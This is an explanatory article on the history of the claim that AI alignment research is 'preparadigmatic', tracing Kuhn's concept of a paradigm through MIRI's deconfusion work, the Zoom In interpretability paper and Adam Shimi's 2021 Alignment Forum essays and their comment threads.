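# How AI alignment came to be called preparadigmatic on its forums, 2019 to 2023

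## What does it mean to call a research field preparadigmatic?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want, and the research field that works on it. Between 2019 and 2023, many of the field's writers came to call it "preparadigmatic", meaning that alignment researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods with which to make progress. That wording follows *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition by Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents, goals and world models are). Dovetail adds that researchers do broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm.

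The word "preparadigmatic" comes from the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is one of the most cited academic books of all time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*. In it, Kuhn writes of a "pre-paradigm" period in the life of a science. Alignment writers use the form "preparadigmatic", with or without a hyphen.

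### How a science develops, in Kuhn's account

Kuhn described scientific progress as a sequence of stages. Before him, most people thought science progressed by adding new truths to old ones and occasionally correcting a mistake.

In the first stage, several schools study the same phenomena but disagree about fundamentals, including theories, procedures and sometimes metaphysics, and they put much of their energy into arguing with one another. Then one school solves some of the shared problems so impressively that researchers leave the other schools to join it. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn says that such an achievement must be unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave that group plenty of problems to solve. Kuhn calls an achievement with both properties a paradigm. He means concrete pieces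 of work that combine law, theory, application and instruments and from which students learn their trade, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions or Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance.

No paradigm explains everything. At first, most of its success is expected rather than achieved, and normal science is the work of achieving it. Researchers measure the quantities that the paradigm makes important, compare predictions with observations, and extend the theory to cases that its first author left open. For example, Newton's work on gravitation implied that the force between two unit masses at unit distance is the same for all kinds of matter. Newton could solve his own problems without knowing the size of that force, and nobody devised an apparatus to measure it for a century after his *Principia*. Kuhn calls this kind of work puzzle-solving. A normal scientist, like someone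 doing a crossword, expects that the problem has a solution and that finding it will depend mainly on skill.

Normal science unintentionally produces anomalies, which are results that violate the expectations researchers have drawn from their paradigm. Researchers usually ignore anomalies or explain them away, and Kuhn thought this stubbornness was useful because it keeps stray results from distracting them. But when especially troublesome anomalies pile up, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, and the field is in crisis.

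Eighteenth-century chemistry went through what Kuhn called a crisis. Chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning bodies released. But they found more and more substances that gained weight when roasted. They adjusted the theory in various ways, such as by supposing that phlogiston had negative weight. By the early 1770s, according to Kuhn, there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases.

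A crisis can end in three ways. Researchers can solve the problem within the old paradigm, leave it to a later generation, or propose a new paradigm and argue over whether to accept it, as they did when Lavoisier's oxygen theory displaced phlogiston. Kuhn defines a scientific revolution as an episode in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces an older one in whole or in part. Normal science then resumes under the new paradigm.

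A field in crisis can look much like a field that has never had a paradigm, because people in both argue over methods and standards. Kuhn notes this resemblance but says that the disagreement in a crisis is narrower and more clearly defined. A field with heated debate about its foundations is therefore preparadigmatic only if it had no earlier consensus.

### Optics before and after Newton

Kuhn's first example of the early stage is the study of light, in a passage that the alignment researcher John Wentworth later applied to his own field. Kuhn writes that no single view of the nature of light was generally accepted at any time from remote antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century. One group of writers held that light consists of particles that material bodies give off. Another thought it was a modification of the medium between the body and the eye. Still others explained it by an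 interaction between the medium and something the eye emits, and there were other mixtures of these ideas. Most of these schools followed some variant of Epicurean, Aristotelian or Platonic philosophy.

The members of a school took for granted both a theory of what light is and their own view of which observations mattered most. They gave the most weight to the optical effects that their theory explained best. They handled other effects with ad hoc additions to the theory, or left them as problems for later. A rival who pointed out an awkward effect presumably did little damage, since the school had never considered that effect central.

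Writers also could not assume that readers shared a starting point, so each one built the subject up again from its foundations, chose supporting experiments fairly freely, and wrote books addressed as much to the other schools as to nature. Kuhn insists that these writers were scientists, and that Newton drew on concepts, phenomena and techniques from all the schools. But he judges the net result of their activity to be "something less than science".

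Newton's theory of light began with a prism that spread a beam of sunlight into a coloured band longer than any existing theory could explain. His *Opticks*, which taught that light consists of material particles, gave the field its first paradigm that nearly everyone accepted. Eighteenth-century physicists therefore looked for the pressure that these particles ought to exert when they strike a solid body. The early wave theorists had no reason to look for it and never had.

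Newton's paradigm lasted about a century. Physicists grew concerned about how badly it fitted diffraction and polarization, and in the early nineteenth century the wave theory of Young and Fresnel took its place. Planck, Einstein and others later replaced the wave theory with photons, which have some characteristics of waves and some of particles. Kuhn counts these later changes as revolutions. The arrival of Newton's paradigm was different, because there was no earlier paradigm to overthrow. Later physicists rejected Newton's account of light, but it had still served as a paradigm because practitioners worked from it.

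Kuhn's second case, the history of electricity, shows in more detail how one school wins. In the early eighteenth century, some experimenters treated attraction and the generation of charge by friction as the basic phenomena, others gave repulsion equal rank, and a third group thought of electricity as a fluid and so concentrated on conduction. Several members of this third group had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the most effective argument for his theory, even though he never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Some time between 1740 and 1780, electricians became able to take their foundations for granted, after pursuing one school's partial view a long way without first settling the foundations by debate.

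### The signs of a first paradigm

Kuhn gives no checklist, but his chapters contain the material for one. The contrasts in this table are his.

| | Before a first paradigm | Once a field has one |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Several compete, and each questions the foundations of the others | Usually one remains, and the profession ignores those who hold out |
| Starting point | Each writer argues from first principles | Researchers leave first principles to the textbooks |
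| Fact-gathering | Close to random, and mostly limited to what lies ready to hand | Researchers select a few phenomena and design special equipment for them |
| Debate over methods, problems and standards | Frequent and deep; it defines schools and seldom produces agreement | Almost absent until the next crisis |
| Publications | Books for anyone with an interest in the subject | Brief articles for colleagues |
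| Progress | Hard to see, except within a school | Obvious to the members of the field |

He also lists some institutional signs. Groups accepting a single paradigm for the first time have usually founded specialist journals and societies and claimed a special place in the curriculum.

Kuhn limits the institutional signs in two ways. First, they apply to the sciences, but not to fields such as medicine, technology and law, which exist chiefly to meet a social need from outside. Alignment arguably resembles those fields, because people took it up out of fear of what AI systems might do. Second, the signs apply only to a period that began about a century and a half before Kuhn wrote, when scientific specialties first organized themselves in this way, and ended shortly before he wrote, when journals and societies had acquired a prestige of their own. After that, people had a motive to found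 a journal whether or not they had a paradigm. By Kuhn's reasoning, then, a new journal or conference in the twenty-first century is weak evidence of a paradigm.

Someone who calls a current field preparadigmatic claims that it has no paradigm and, by using the prefix, implies that it will get one. The signs in the table bear only on the first claim. Kuhn could call the early years of his historical cases "pre-paradigm" because he knew that those fields had later acquired paradigms. He did not think this outcome was assured. He called the road to a firm consensus "extraordinarily arduous", found it surprising that the early divergences ever largely disappear, and left open which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm.

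### The Postscript's revision

Kuhn replied to his critics in a Postscript written in 1969 and published in the second edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1970). The philosopher Margaret Masterman had concluded that he used "paradigm" in at least twenty-two different ways. Kuhn attributed most of these to stylistic inconsistencies and kept two meanings. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that the members of a scientific community share, including formulas such as *f* = *ma*, models such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, values, and techniques. He proposed calling this a "disciplinary matrix". In the narrow sense, a paradigm is one part of that matrix, the solved problems that researchers use as examples for solving others. Kuhn considered the narrow sense the deeper one.

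He also withdrew part of his account of how a science matures. He now wrote that every scientific community has shared elements of the kind he had called a paradigm, and that this is true even of the rival schools in a field's early stage. On this revised view, a maturing field exchanges one kind of paradigm for another. A mature field's paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and ensures that a really clever practitioner will succeed. Researchers can do normal science only with a paradigm of that kind.

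Under Kuhn's revised account, those who thought of light as particles had a paradigm long before Newton, with favoured observations and ways of explaining them, but it could not supply them with soluble puzzles. Taken literally, "preparadigmatic" is then a misnomer, and it matters which version of Kuhn's account a speaker has in mind. Under the 1962 version, a critic could challenge the label by finding a group within the field whose members share assumptions, methods and model results. Under the revised version, every school has these, so the critic would need to show that the group's shared work lets its members pose and solve puzzles.

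In another change, Kuhn's Postscript says that a paradigm primarily governs a group of practitioners rather than a subject matter, so an investigator has to identify the group before looking for what its members share. For small specialties, Kuhn suggested looking at who attends special conferences, who receives drafts before publication, and who corresponds with or cites whom. He expected to find communities of perhaps a hundred people, sometimes far fewer. Whether alignment has a paradigm may therefore depend on who counts as an alignment researcher.

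### Alignment and its forums around 2018

In 2018 AI alignment was a small, young field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had begun the work on agent foundations. Other researchers, at universities and at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, studied alignment with the machine-learning systems of the time. They all worried that a capable AI system might pursue something other than what its makers intended.

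Much of the discussion took place on three connected websites. LessWrong is the forum of a community whose members want to improve their reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, started it in 2009, and AI has been a regular topic there ever since. The AI Alignment Forum is narrower and publishes technical research on alignment. According to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*, it replaced an Agent Foundations Forum from about 2015. Its makers announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October. They wanted a place online where the leading researchers could discuss new ideas and new researchers could enter the field. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, so specialists and beginners have largely read the same texts. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members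 often give AI risk a high priority.

Readers on all three sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. A higher score can make a post or comment more visible, depending on how a page sorts its entries, and the votes also count towards the author's own karma, as Maxwell explained in an older LessWrong *FAQ*. Users with more karma cast heavier votes. An ordinary vote on LessWrong is worth one point from a new user and two from a user with 1,000 karma, according to LessWrong's *Vote strength*. Readers can also hold the button down to cast a "strong" vote, which on the EA Forum is worth one point from a new user, six from a user with 1,000 karma and at most sixteen, according to that forum's *Vote strength*. Ten points on the EA Forum can therefore come from ten new users or from two strong votes by users with 500 karma each. Karma is a rough measure of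 how well readers received a post, weighted towards established users, and a reader who upvoted a long essay may have had no opinion on a passing remark in it that the field was preparadigmatic.

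## Who described alignment this way before 2021?

No known written description of alignment as "preparadigmatic" is dated before 2021. The closest is *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, which applied Kuhn's term to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. By then, alignment researchers had been saying for years that their basic concepts were confused, but they used different words.

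The word may still have been common. Search engines do not reliably match an exact word, and a passing remark in a comment, newsletter or career guide is easy to miss. Funders also wrote about the field. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), for instance, explains grants to 21 recipients worth $875,150 in total. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi later reported that he had come across the topic only in private conversation, and Olah and colleagues credit conversations with Tom McGrath of DeepMind for introducing them to Kuhn's work. These two reports suggest that the comparison with Kuhn spread by word of mouth before many people wrote it down.

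### Confusion and "deconfusion"

The complaint about confused concepts goes back to when people called the goal "Friendly AI". The LessWrong essay *So You Want to Save the World* called the nature of the problem space unclear and questioned whether Friendly AI was even a coherent idea, given how confused human values are. Some problems resisted precise statement, and the writer could not tell which were "irreparably confused" and which only awaited a new insight.

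In a November 2018 strategy update, MIRI (2018) said its research aimed to resolve enough fundamental confusion about alignment and intelligence for people to think clearly about AI risks before the technology could cause a catastrophe. Nate Soares, who wrote much of the update, called this work "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

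Soares's first example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he understood it because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out, even though he was a lesser mathematician than those of 1700. Soares thought conversations about AI risk had changed in the same way. In 1998 serious thinkers still made objections such as "we could just unplug it", but by 2018 a fourteen-year-old could get past them by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

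MIRI also took examples from the history of science. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed their content in three lines of mathematics. Archimedes did useful work in both integral and differential calculus long before anyone had a formal calculus to teach. According to Soares, these fields began to grow quickly once people formalized the intuitions and could pass them on accurately. A footnote also lists the reworking of Newton's laws by Lagrange and Hamilton, Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis, the slow acceptance of complex numbers, and the formal foundations of mathematics.

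Soares mentioned neither Kuhn nor paradigms when he explained deconfusion, and his examples do not fit Kuhn's preparadigmatic stage. Kuhn counted mathematics among the few fields whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory, so the mathematicians who were confused about infinity in 1700 already had a paradigm. Faraday began decades after Franklin had given electricians a common starting point. Lagrange and Hamilton restated a mechanics that physicists already shared, which is normal science. A community can agree on a paradigm and still be badly confused about one of its central concepts, so calling alignment confused is not the same as calling it preparadigmatic.

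Soares's account of what remained confused in 2018 comes closer to Kuhn, because researchers who cannot state their problem do not yet have puzzles in Kuhn's sense. His example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Nobody expects AlphaGo to take over the world, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. Some alignment difficulties seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that means. The system does not need to consider an exact description of reality, since ancient humans reasoned well without knowing that physical equations could describe the universe. Perhaps it has to build a small internal model of the whole of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused,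 and he wrote that "we are currently confused about how to precisely name the alignment problem".

He also argued that nobody needs clear concepts to build a dangerous system. Evolution produced human intelligence without any model of it, and humans then pursued goals, such as ice cream and birth control, that run against the spread of their genes. Engineers who search for capable systems by trial and improvement might get a similar result. MIRI thought that alignment researchers had a deadline, unlike Kuhn's opticians, who could take two thousand years to work out their foundations.

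MIRI's work on embedded agency had the same purpose. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. It has no sharp boundary with its environment, it is smaller than that environment, it must reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. MIRI said that solving these problems would not directly tell anyone how to build an aligned system, but was meant to remove confusions so that later developers could see the problem clearly. To explain further why existing concepts were too imprecise, the update cited *Embedded Agency*, a recent sequence by the MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. It also cited a parable by Yudkowsky in which people try to reach the Moon before they understand Newtonian mechanics or calculus. Even this parable does not describe a field without a paradigm, because astronomers before Newton had Ptolemy's.

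### Signs of rival schools

The update contains evidence of the kind of division that Kuhn described. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said there that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" if she did not have the concept of deconfusion. MIRI guessed that most outsiders would think its new research had no practical interest, and admitted that its evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Readers could see progress only if they shared MIRI's idea of it. Similarly, each of Kuhn's early schools of optics gave most weight to the phenomena its own theory explained best.

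Readers disagreed about foundations as well. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the update from LessWrong, where the post drew twelve comments. A commenter called rk contrasted two views of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks. The "MIRI view" was that both building AGI and making it safe might need many fundamental insights. The "Paul Christiano view", named after a researcher then at OpenAI, was that AGI might need no such insights, and that researchers could work on aligning existing kinds of systems. The commenter asked whether one could coherently support both. Another, John_Maxwell, complained that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses. In machine learning the word usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing its environment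 to suit its preferences, and he doubted that the two had much in common. Ben Pace asked for more historical examples of deconfusion and asked whether the idea was itself confused. Nobody in the thread answered him or called the field preparadigmatic.

However, MIRI also said in the update that its new research, which used software to test ideas, seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than its earlier theoretical agenda had. It could therefore use good engineers from various backgrounds, where before it had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. This resembles the mature paradigm of Kuhn's Postscript, which gives any competent practitioner puzzles and clues to solving them. But MIRI had decided to keep most of this research private, so outsiders could not build on it. One reason it gave was that solitary or isolated people had often done early-stage scientific work, perhaps because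 isolation let them find a new way to divide up a phenomenon without constantly translating it into other people's language.

A few months later, MIRI recommended independence to newcomers too. Its *Alignment Research Field Guide*, in circulation by March 2019, advises local volunteer groups to list what confuses them, pick the most interesting question and try to make it precise, reading existing papers only when the question calls for it. It recommends spending fewer than half of their meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, on existing material. MIRI hoped for "a field full of explorers, not exploiters", rather than a hundred bright people asking the same questions from the same assumptions. A physics student, by contrast, learns from solved textbook problems without re-examining first principles.

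The guide does not use Kuhn's vocabulary, and its advice is weak evidence about the state of the field. MIRI also thought that practising independent thought was the best way to become a researcher, which someone might believe even about a mature science. Stronger evidence comes from the LessWrong user TurnTrout, who studied how to limit an AI system's impact on the world. *Under what circumstances is "don't look at existing research" good advice?*, a question from December 2019, quotes him as saying that he ignored existing thinking as far as possible when he began on a problem, because he expected existing work to be confused and unhelpful. He was judging the literature, and few people could make the same judgement about a field with a paradigm.

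### "Paradigm" as a kind of technology

Some alignment writers of the time used "paradigm" to mean a method for building AI systems, without implying anything about the maturity of their field. In the thread Bensinger started, TurnTrout worried about duplicating MIRI's secret insights on "some new optimization paradigm". John_Maxwell proposed that several teams each develop its own paradigm, much as NASA has had three teams write the same software and let the versions vote.

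A 2018 blog post about a "paradigmatic gap" used the word in a similar way. It challenged the assumption that safety techniques for machine-learning systems will still be useful when much more powerful systems arrive. The blogger compared safety researchers to planners in 1890s New York, which had over a hundred thousand working horses. The planners could have worked hard on removing manure, but the car made that problem irrelevant and brought new ones, such as exhaust fumes and drunk drivers. Similarly, AI developers might no longer finish training a system before deploying it, or might stop using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The post was the basis for the first topic in a session at the EA Global conference in London. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* reports on the session, which its writer ran with the safety researcher Jan Leike.

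The blogger assumed that AI already had a paradigm, in the sense of a settled set of tools and procedures, and warned that it might not last. He added in a footnote that he did not mean Kuhn's paradigm shifts. Accepting or rejecting his argument doesn't commit anyone to a view about how mature safety research was.

### Interpretability in 2020

Unlike all these texts, *Zoom In* uses Kuhn's term in Kuhn's sense and argues that it fits interpretability. Olah and colleagues wrote that Kuhn's description of pre-paradigmatic fields seemed "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability, where researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. They supported this by quoting an interview with the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, who doubted that interpretability even had the right definitions.

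They paid most attention to the lack of shared standards. Researchers trained in deep learning tended to want a benchmark for interpretability methods, while those who studied human-computer interaction might prefer to test the methods on users. Both groups had brought their standards from a neighbouring field. Kuhn's early schools also disagreed about standards, so this is relevant evidence, although it rests on the writers' knowledge of their colleagues rather than on a survey.

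They use Kuhn's term "extraordinary science" loosely, applying it both to fields that have never had a paradigm and to fields whose paradigm is in crisis, although Kuhn distinguished the two. This matters little here, since nobody claimed that interpretability had once had a paradigm and lost it.

Olah and colleagues then proposed addressing this by studying neural networks as a biologist studies organisms. They started with circuits, which are small groups of connected neurons. For example, an image-recognition network contains neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. They found that an earlier curve-detecting neuron connects to a later one for a similar angle through strong positive weights laid out in the shape of the curve. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron. Claims about such a circuit are falsifiable, because someone who understands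 it should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Olah and colleagues hoped that circuits could be a foundation for all of interpretability.

They described their own field, interpretability, as pre-paradigmatic while offering it a possible paradigm. They didn't say the same of alignment, and it doesn't follow that alignment is pre-paradigmatic too. Many alignment researchers want to use interpretability to check what an AI system is doing, but they can lack a good tool for this and still agree about their field's problems.

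The passage reached alignment readers through a LessWrong post on *Zoom In*, which quoted the lines about how hard it is to judge work in "a pre-paradigmatic field". The post's author was hopeful that once researchers had established that networks contain meaningful features and circuits, discovering more of them would become a legitimate scientific endeavour, especially if the same ones recurred across many networks. That is close to Kuhn's requirement that a first paradigm leave its followers plenty of problems to solve. Olah and colleagues were more cautious about whether circuits recur. They had seen a few simple features, such as curve detectors, in several image-recognition networks, but called this evidence anecdotal.

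## How did essays on how alignment research produces knowledge take up the claim?

In early 2021 Adam Shimi published an essay on the Alignment Forum that applied Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to alignment as a whole. Shimi had done a PhD on the theory of distributed computing and had become interested in epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge. He wrote several more essays that year on how alignment research produces knowledge. In the first essay he says outright that alignment is not paradigmatic. He hardly mentions paradigms in the later ones, but he gives a reason why alignment researchers might find it hard to agree on one.

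### Placing a post by its author

Shimi proposed what he called an epistemological framing of alignment research. He began by describing how he read a new post on the Alignment Forum. To work out how it related to the rest of the field, he would use the author's name and a few keywords to guess which school it belonged to, such as "Paul Christiano's kind of research" or MIRI's work on embedded agency. He considered this a weak way of understanding where new research fits.

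Shimi contrasted alignment with complexity theory, the branch of theoretical computer science that sorts problems by the resources, usually time, needed to solve them on a computer. Readers of a complexity theory paper do not need to know who wrote it. The paper usually contains one of a few familiar types of result, such as a new algorithm or a lower bound, which is a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. Students learn how to interpret each type and how it helps the field define classes of problems and show that they differ. Authors rely on the same training when they explain why their work matters. Shimi concluded that, in Kuhn's terms, "Complexity Theory is paradigmatic and AI Alignment isn't."

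This is close to Kuhn's contrast between the early schools of optics and researchers who share a paradigm. But Shimi's evidence was his own experience as a reader. He did not ask other researchers to place posts with the names removed. Readers might also need the author's name even in a field that had a paradigm, because forum posts are often informal and may leave out the passage on related work, where an academic would say how a result connects with earlier ones.

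### Defining, exploring and solving

Shimi said that the benefits of a paradigm had led "multiple people" to argue that alignment should become paradigmatic. He agreed that the field should have paradigms but wanted them to be parts of a larger structure.

Shimi described this structure by stating the alignment problem as "Make AIs well-behaved" and treating both terms as placeholders. "AIs" stands for the systems that people will end up building, and "well-behaved" for what people actually want those systems to do. Researchers can define either term, explore what a definition implies, or assume a definition of each and try to solve the resulting problem. He kept exploration separate from definition because nobody sees all the consequences of a definition at once.

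Work on "AIs" resembles natural science, since it concerns something that happens in the world. Forecasts of when and how people will build advanced AI help define the term. If researchers assume that such systems will use deep learning, studying today's neural networks is exploration. Shimi called this normal science within the deep learning paradigm. Work on "well-behaved" is more like theoretical computer science, because researchers try to formalize a philosophical idea.

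Shimi used logical induction, a result from MIRI, to show that a single paper can make more than one kind of contribution. A program with limited computing power cannot immediately work out every consequence of the facts it has. It may have the rules of arithmetic without having worked out whether a particular very long number is prime, so it needs a reasonable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The paper on logical induction sets out a criterion for doing this well, which in Shimi's framing defines part of what "well-behaved" means for an embedded agent. The paper also contributes a solution, in the form of algorithms called logical inductors that meet the criterion. A later proof about what else follows from the criterion would count as exploration. Separating the contributions lets a critic reject the criterion as a definition of good reasoning and still accept the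 proof that logical inductors satisfy it.

Shimi also described work in the solving category by the assumptions behind it. Besides logical inductors, he discussed Christiano's proposal for training AI systems by iterated distillation and amplification, and a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about the limits of inferring people's preferences from their behavior.

| Work | What "AIs" means | What "well-behaved" means | Kind of result |
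|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated distillation and amplification | Deep learning models that answer questions | Answering as a person would after consulting many copies of themselves, who can consult further copies | Proposed solution |
| Armstrong and Mindermann's proof | Systems that learn by deep reinforcement learning | Fitting observed human behaviour | Impossibility result |
| Logical inductors | Embedded agents | Handling uncertainty about logic reasonably | Proposed solution |

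These examples are better evidence of a missing paradigm than the habit of checking an author's name. The three pieces of work assume different kinds of AI system and have different aims, so progress on one may be irrelevant to the others. People who shared a paradigm would at least agree on which problem they were trying to solve. But each row describes a coherent line of research with its own assumptions and idea of a good result. On the revised account in Kuhn's Postscript, each line could have its own paradigm, though perhaps an immature one.

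Shimi admitted that the categories were untidy. John Wentworth's research on abstraction, for instance, fitted none of them, because Shimi considered it a building block for several. The definitions also depend on each other. "Inner alignment", the problem of making a trained system's own goals match those its developers trained it for, arises only if "AIs" means systems that learn. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had already made a similar proposal, which Shimi learned of when Shah commented on his draft. Shah wanted alignment work to include a model of how people will develop AI and a model of how it will go wrong. Shimi's framing differs mainly in asking what people want from AI rather than what might go wrong.

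### Why Shimi did not want a single paradigm

Shimi saw only two straightforward ways to give alignment a single paradigm. The field could unite around a fundamental abstraction, or it could fix the terms of the problem.

Several people had suggested agency as the abstraction. They thought that someone who completely understood what an agent is would no longer find it difficult to align an AI. The study of computability in theoretical computer science offers a precedent. Shimi identified its paradigm with the Church–Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything that a physical process can. Researchers can therefore study what is computable by studying Turing machines and equivalent models.

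Shimi supported research on agency but objected to making it the whole field. He argued that paradigms suit the study of a phenomenon or an abstraction, whereas alignment is a search for the solution to a particular problem. A complete theory of agency might provide that solution. But judging from history, he thought a field's first paradigm is usually badly suited to the questions that later paradigms treat as fundamental. Moving through successive paradigms takes decades at best and sometimes centuries, so he considered it reckless to depend on that process alone if powerful AI might arrive soon.

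The other way to unite the field would be for everyone to adopt the same definitions of "AIs" and "well-behaved", though Shimi noted that this stretches the meaning of "paradigm". Shared definitions would give researchers a well-defined setting for their work. But researchers did not yet know enough to choose the definitions, especially that of "well-behaved", and they might make steady progress on the wrong problem. Shimi preferred to let several sets of assumptions coexist while some researchers kept examining them.

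Both arguments are about what alignment researchers should do, and a person could accept them whether or not the field had a paradigm. But the first also bears on the claim itself. If alignment is the search for a solution to a practical problem, it may belong with medicine and technology, and Kuhn did not apply all his signs of a first paradigm to those fields. One commenter agreed that alignment is more like engineering than like mathematics or science, and added that engineering has many coexisting paradigms. His example was programming, where loops and recursion are different ways to repeat a step and can do the same things. He wrote that it would be a nuisance if people who used one always had to describe their work in terms of the other. On this view, alignment could always have a variety of approaches, and calling it "preparadigmatic" would wrongly suggest that it is at an early stage.

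Shimi planned to test his framing by using it to review posts on the Alignment Forum with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, who were less invested in it than he was. They deliberately included posts that did not fit it neatly. He hoped this would let him falsify the claim that the framing was useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose writing on AI timelines Shimi had cited as an example, pointed out in the comments that the result would depend on Shimi's own judgement of what helped.

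### The comments on the framing essay

Kokotajlo also asked who had been arguing that alignment should become paradigmatic, and for links to their arguments. Shimi had no links. He replied that he "only saw this topic pop up in personal conversation" and did not want to name people who had only discussed it with him on a call or in a chat. He found the lack of published arguments frustrating too. He also said that his own previous draft had argued for making alignment paradigmatic, a view he was now qualifying.

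Kokotajlo's main objection was that Shimi treated being paradigmatic as a yes-or-no property of a field. Kokotajlo instead pictured a large space of research, some of which clumps together into paradigms. He thought people draw the boundaries of fields partly around these clumps, so a large enough paradigm gets called a field. Paradigms can contain smaller paradigms, and some clumps are borderline cases, depending on how organised and unified they are. On this view, Shimi's proposal was itself an attempt to make alignment more paradigmatic, because it gave separate lines of research a common structure. Shimi largely accepted this point and said his last rewrite was meant to hint at the right way to make the field paradigmatic.

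If having a paradigm is a matter of degree, as the objection implies, the existence of several schools does not settle whether alignment is preparadigmatic, and a critic can ask how much the schools share. The answer may also depend on the group, as Kuhn's Postscript implies. For example, people working on embedded agency might have agreed on more than Alignment Forum users as a whole did.

Kokotajlo thought people were already trying to write the field's future paradigm. He listed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Richard Ngo's essays on AI safety from first principles, the work of Christiano and of MIRI, and CAIS, a proposal to treat advanced AI as a collection of services. Any of these might become the paradigm that everyone followed, if things went as well as their authors hoped. In his experience, such people were already fairly good at not committing too early to one approach, so he asked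 what Shimi wanted them to do differently. Shimi answered that calling these works paradigms for the whole field caused confusion. With his framing, a reader could break each one down and see which assumptions about "AIs" and "well-behaved" it shared with the others.

Raymond Arnold, who worked on the LessWrong website, likewise doubted that anyone held the position Shimi was criticising. He heard "lots of people saying" that "AI Alignment is preparadigmatic, and that makes it confusing and hard to navigate." He distinguished this complaint from a proposal to reach the paradigmatic stage soon, which he didn't know of anyone making. After learning that Shimi's discussions had taken place in private, he suggested that someone might have told Shimi it was annoying that alignment was pre-paradigmatic, and that Shimi might have mistaken this for a demand to make it paradigmatic as quickly as possible.

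Arnold's comment is one of the earliest known written uses of "preparadigmatic" to describe alignment, and he was reporting what other people said. Shimi had written only that alignment was not paradigmatic. Arnold's comment and Shimi's difficulty in finding anything to link to suggest that in early 2021 the description was familiar in conversation but still rare in writing. That conclusion depends on two people's recollections. Neither named a speaker, and Arnold's "lots of people" may refer mostly to the circle around LessWrong.

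Nobody in the thread argued that alignment already had a paradigm. In a summary of the essay drafted for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, one commenter wrote that researchers were "not yet sufficiently deconfused" to commit to one. The commenter thus combined MIRI's term with Kuhn's and treated confusion as the reason a paradigm would be premature. Agreement among a few commenters is weak evidence that alignment was preparadigmatic, since people who disagreed, such as machine learning researchers with settled methods, may not have read the essay or replied.

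Arnold offered some independent support for Shimi's opening observation. He too needed to know who had written an alignment post, and what else that person thought about, before he could respond to it. He considered asking authors to spend more time explaining their assumptions but worried that this would fill posts with boilerplate. The remedy he considered fits the explanation that the difficulty comes partly from how people write for a forum.

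### Studying a problem that does not exist yet

Shimi turned from the field's structure to its methods in *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (October 2021), which opens with a request to cure a disease that has not yet appeared. A doctor cannot gather data about the disease or test drugs for it, because nobody has it. Shimi thought alignment looked even more hopeless, because nobody had seen the problem and the technology it concerned, AI with roughly human abilities or greater, did not exist.

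He called a way of producing knowledge an "epistemic strategy". The main strategy of science is to build a model, make a prediction from it and test the prediction. Scientists can do this even when they can't directly observe what they study. Astronomers can't see a black hole, for instance, but they can observe the light from matter falling into it and the gravitational waves from two black holes merging. Either observation can show that the model is wrong. Engineers who don't yet know how to solve a problem reliably try the best solution they can think of, see how it fails and try again.

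Shimi argued that neither strategy transfers fully to alignment. Researchers can experiment on current AI systems and build small versions of the problem, but they then have to argue that the results will hold for much more capable systems, which they cannot test until such systems exist. Even then, trial and error may fail, because a powerful system might be so dangerous that its makers have only one chance to get the solution right.

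In an earlier draft, Shimi had concluded that science and engineering could do nothing for alignment. He withdrew that conclusion and wrote that he wanted people to take inspiration from both. He ultimately argued that, when applied to alignment, their methods lose the reliability that normally lets people use them without much thought. He therefore wanted alignment researchers to draw on every strategy they can find, including those of philosophy, and to state openly which ones they are using.

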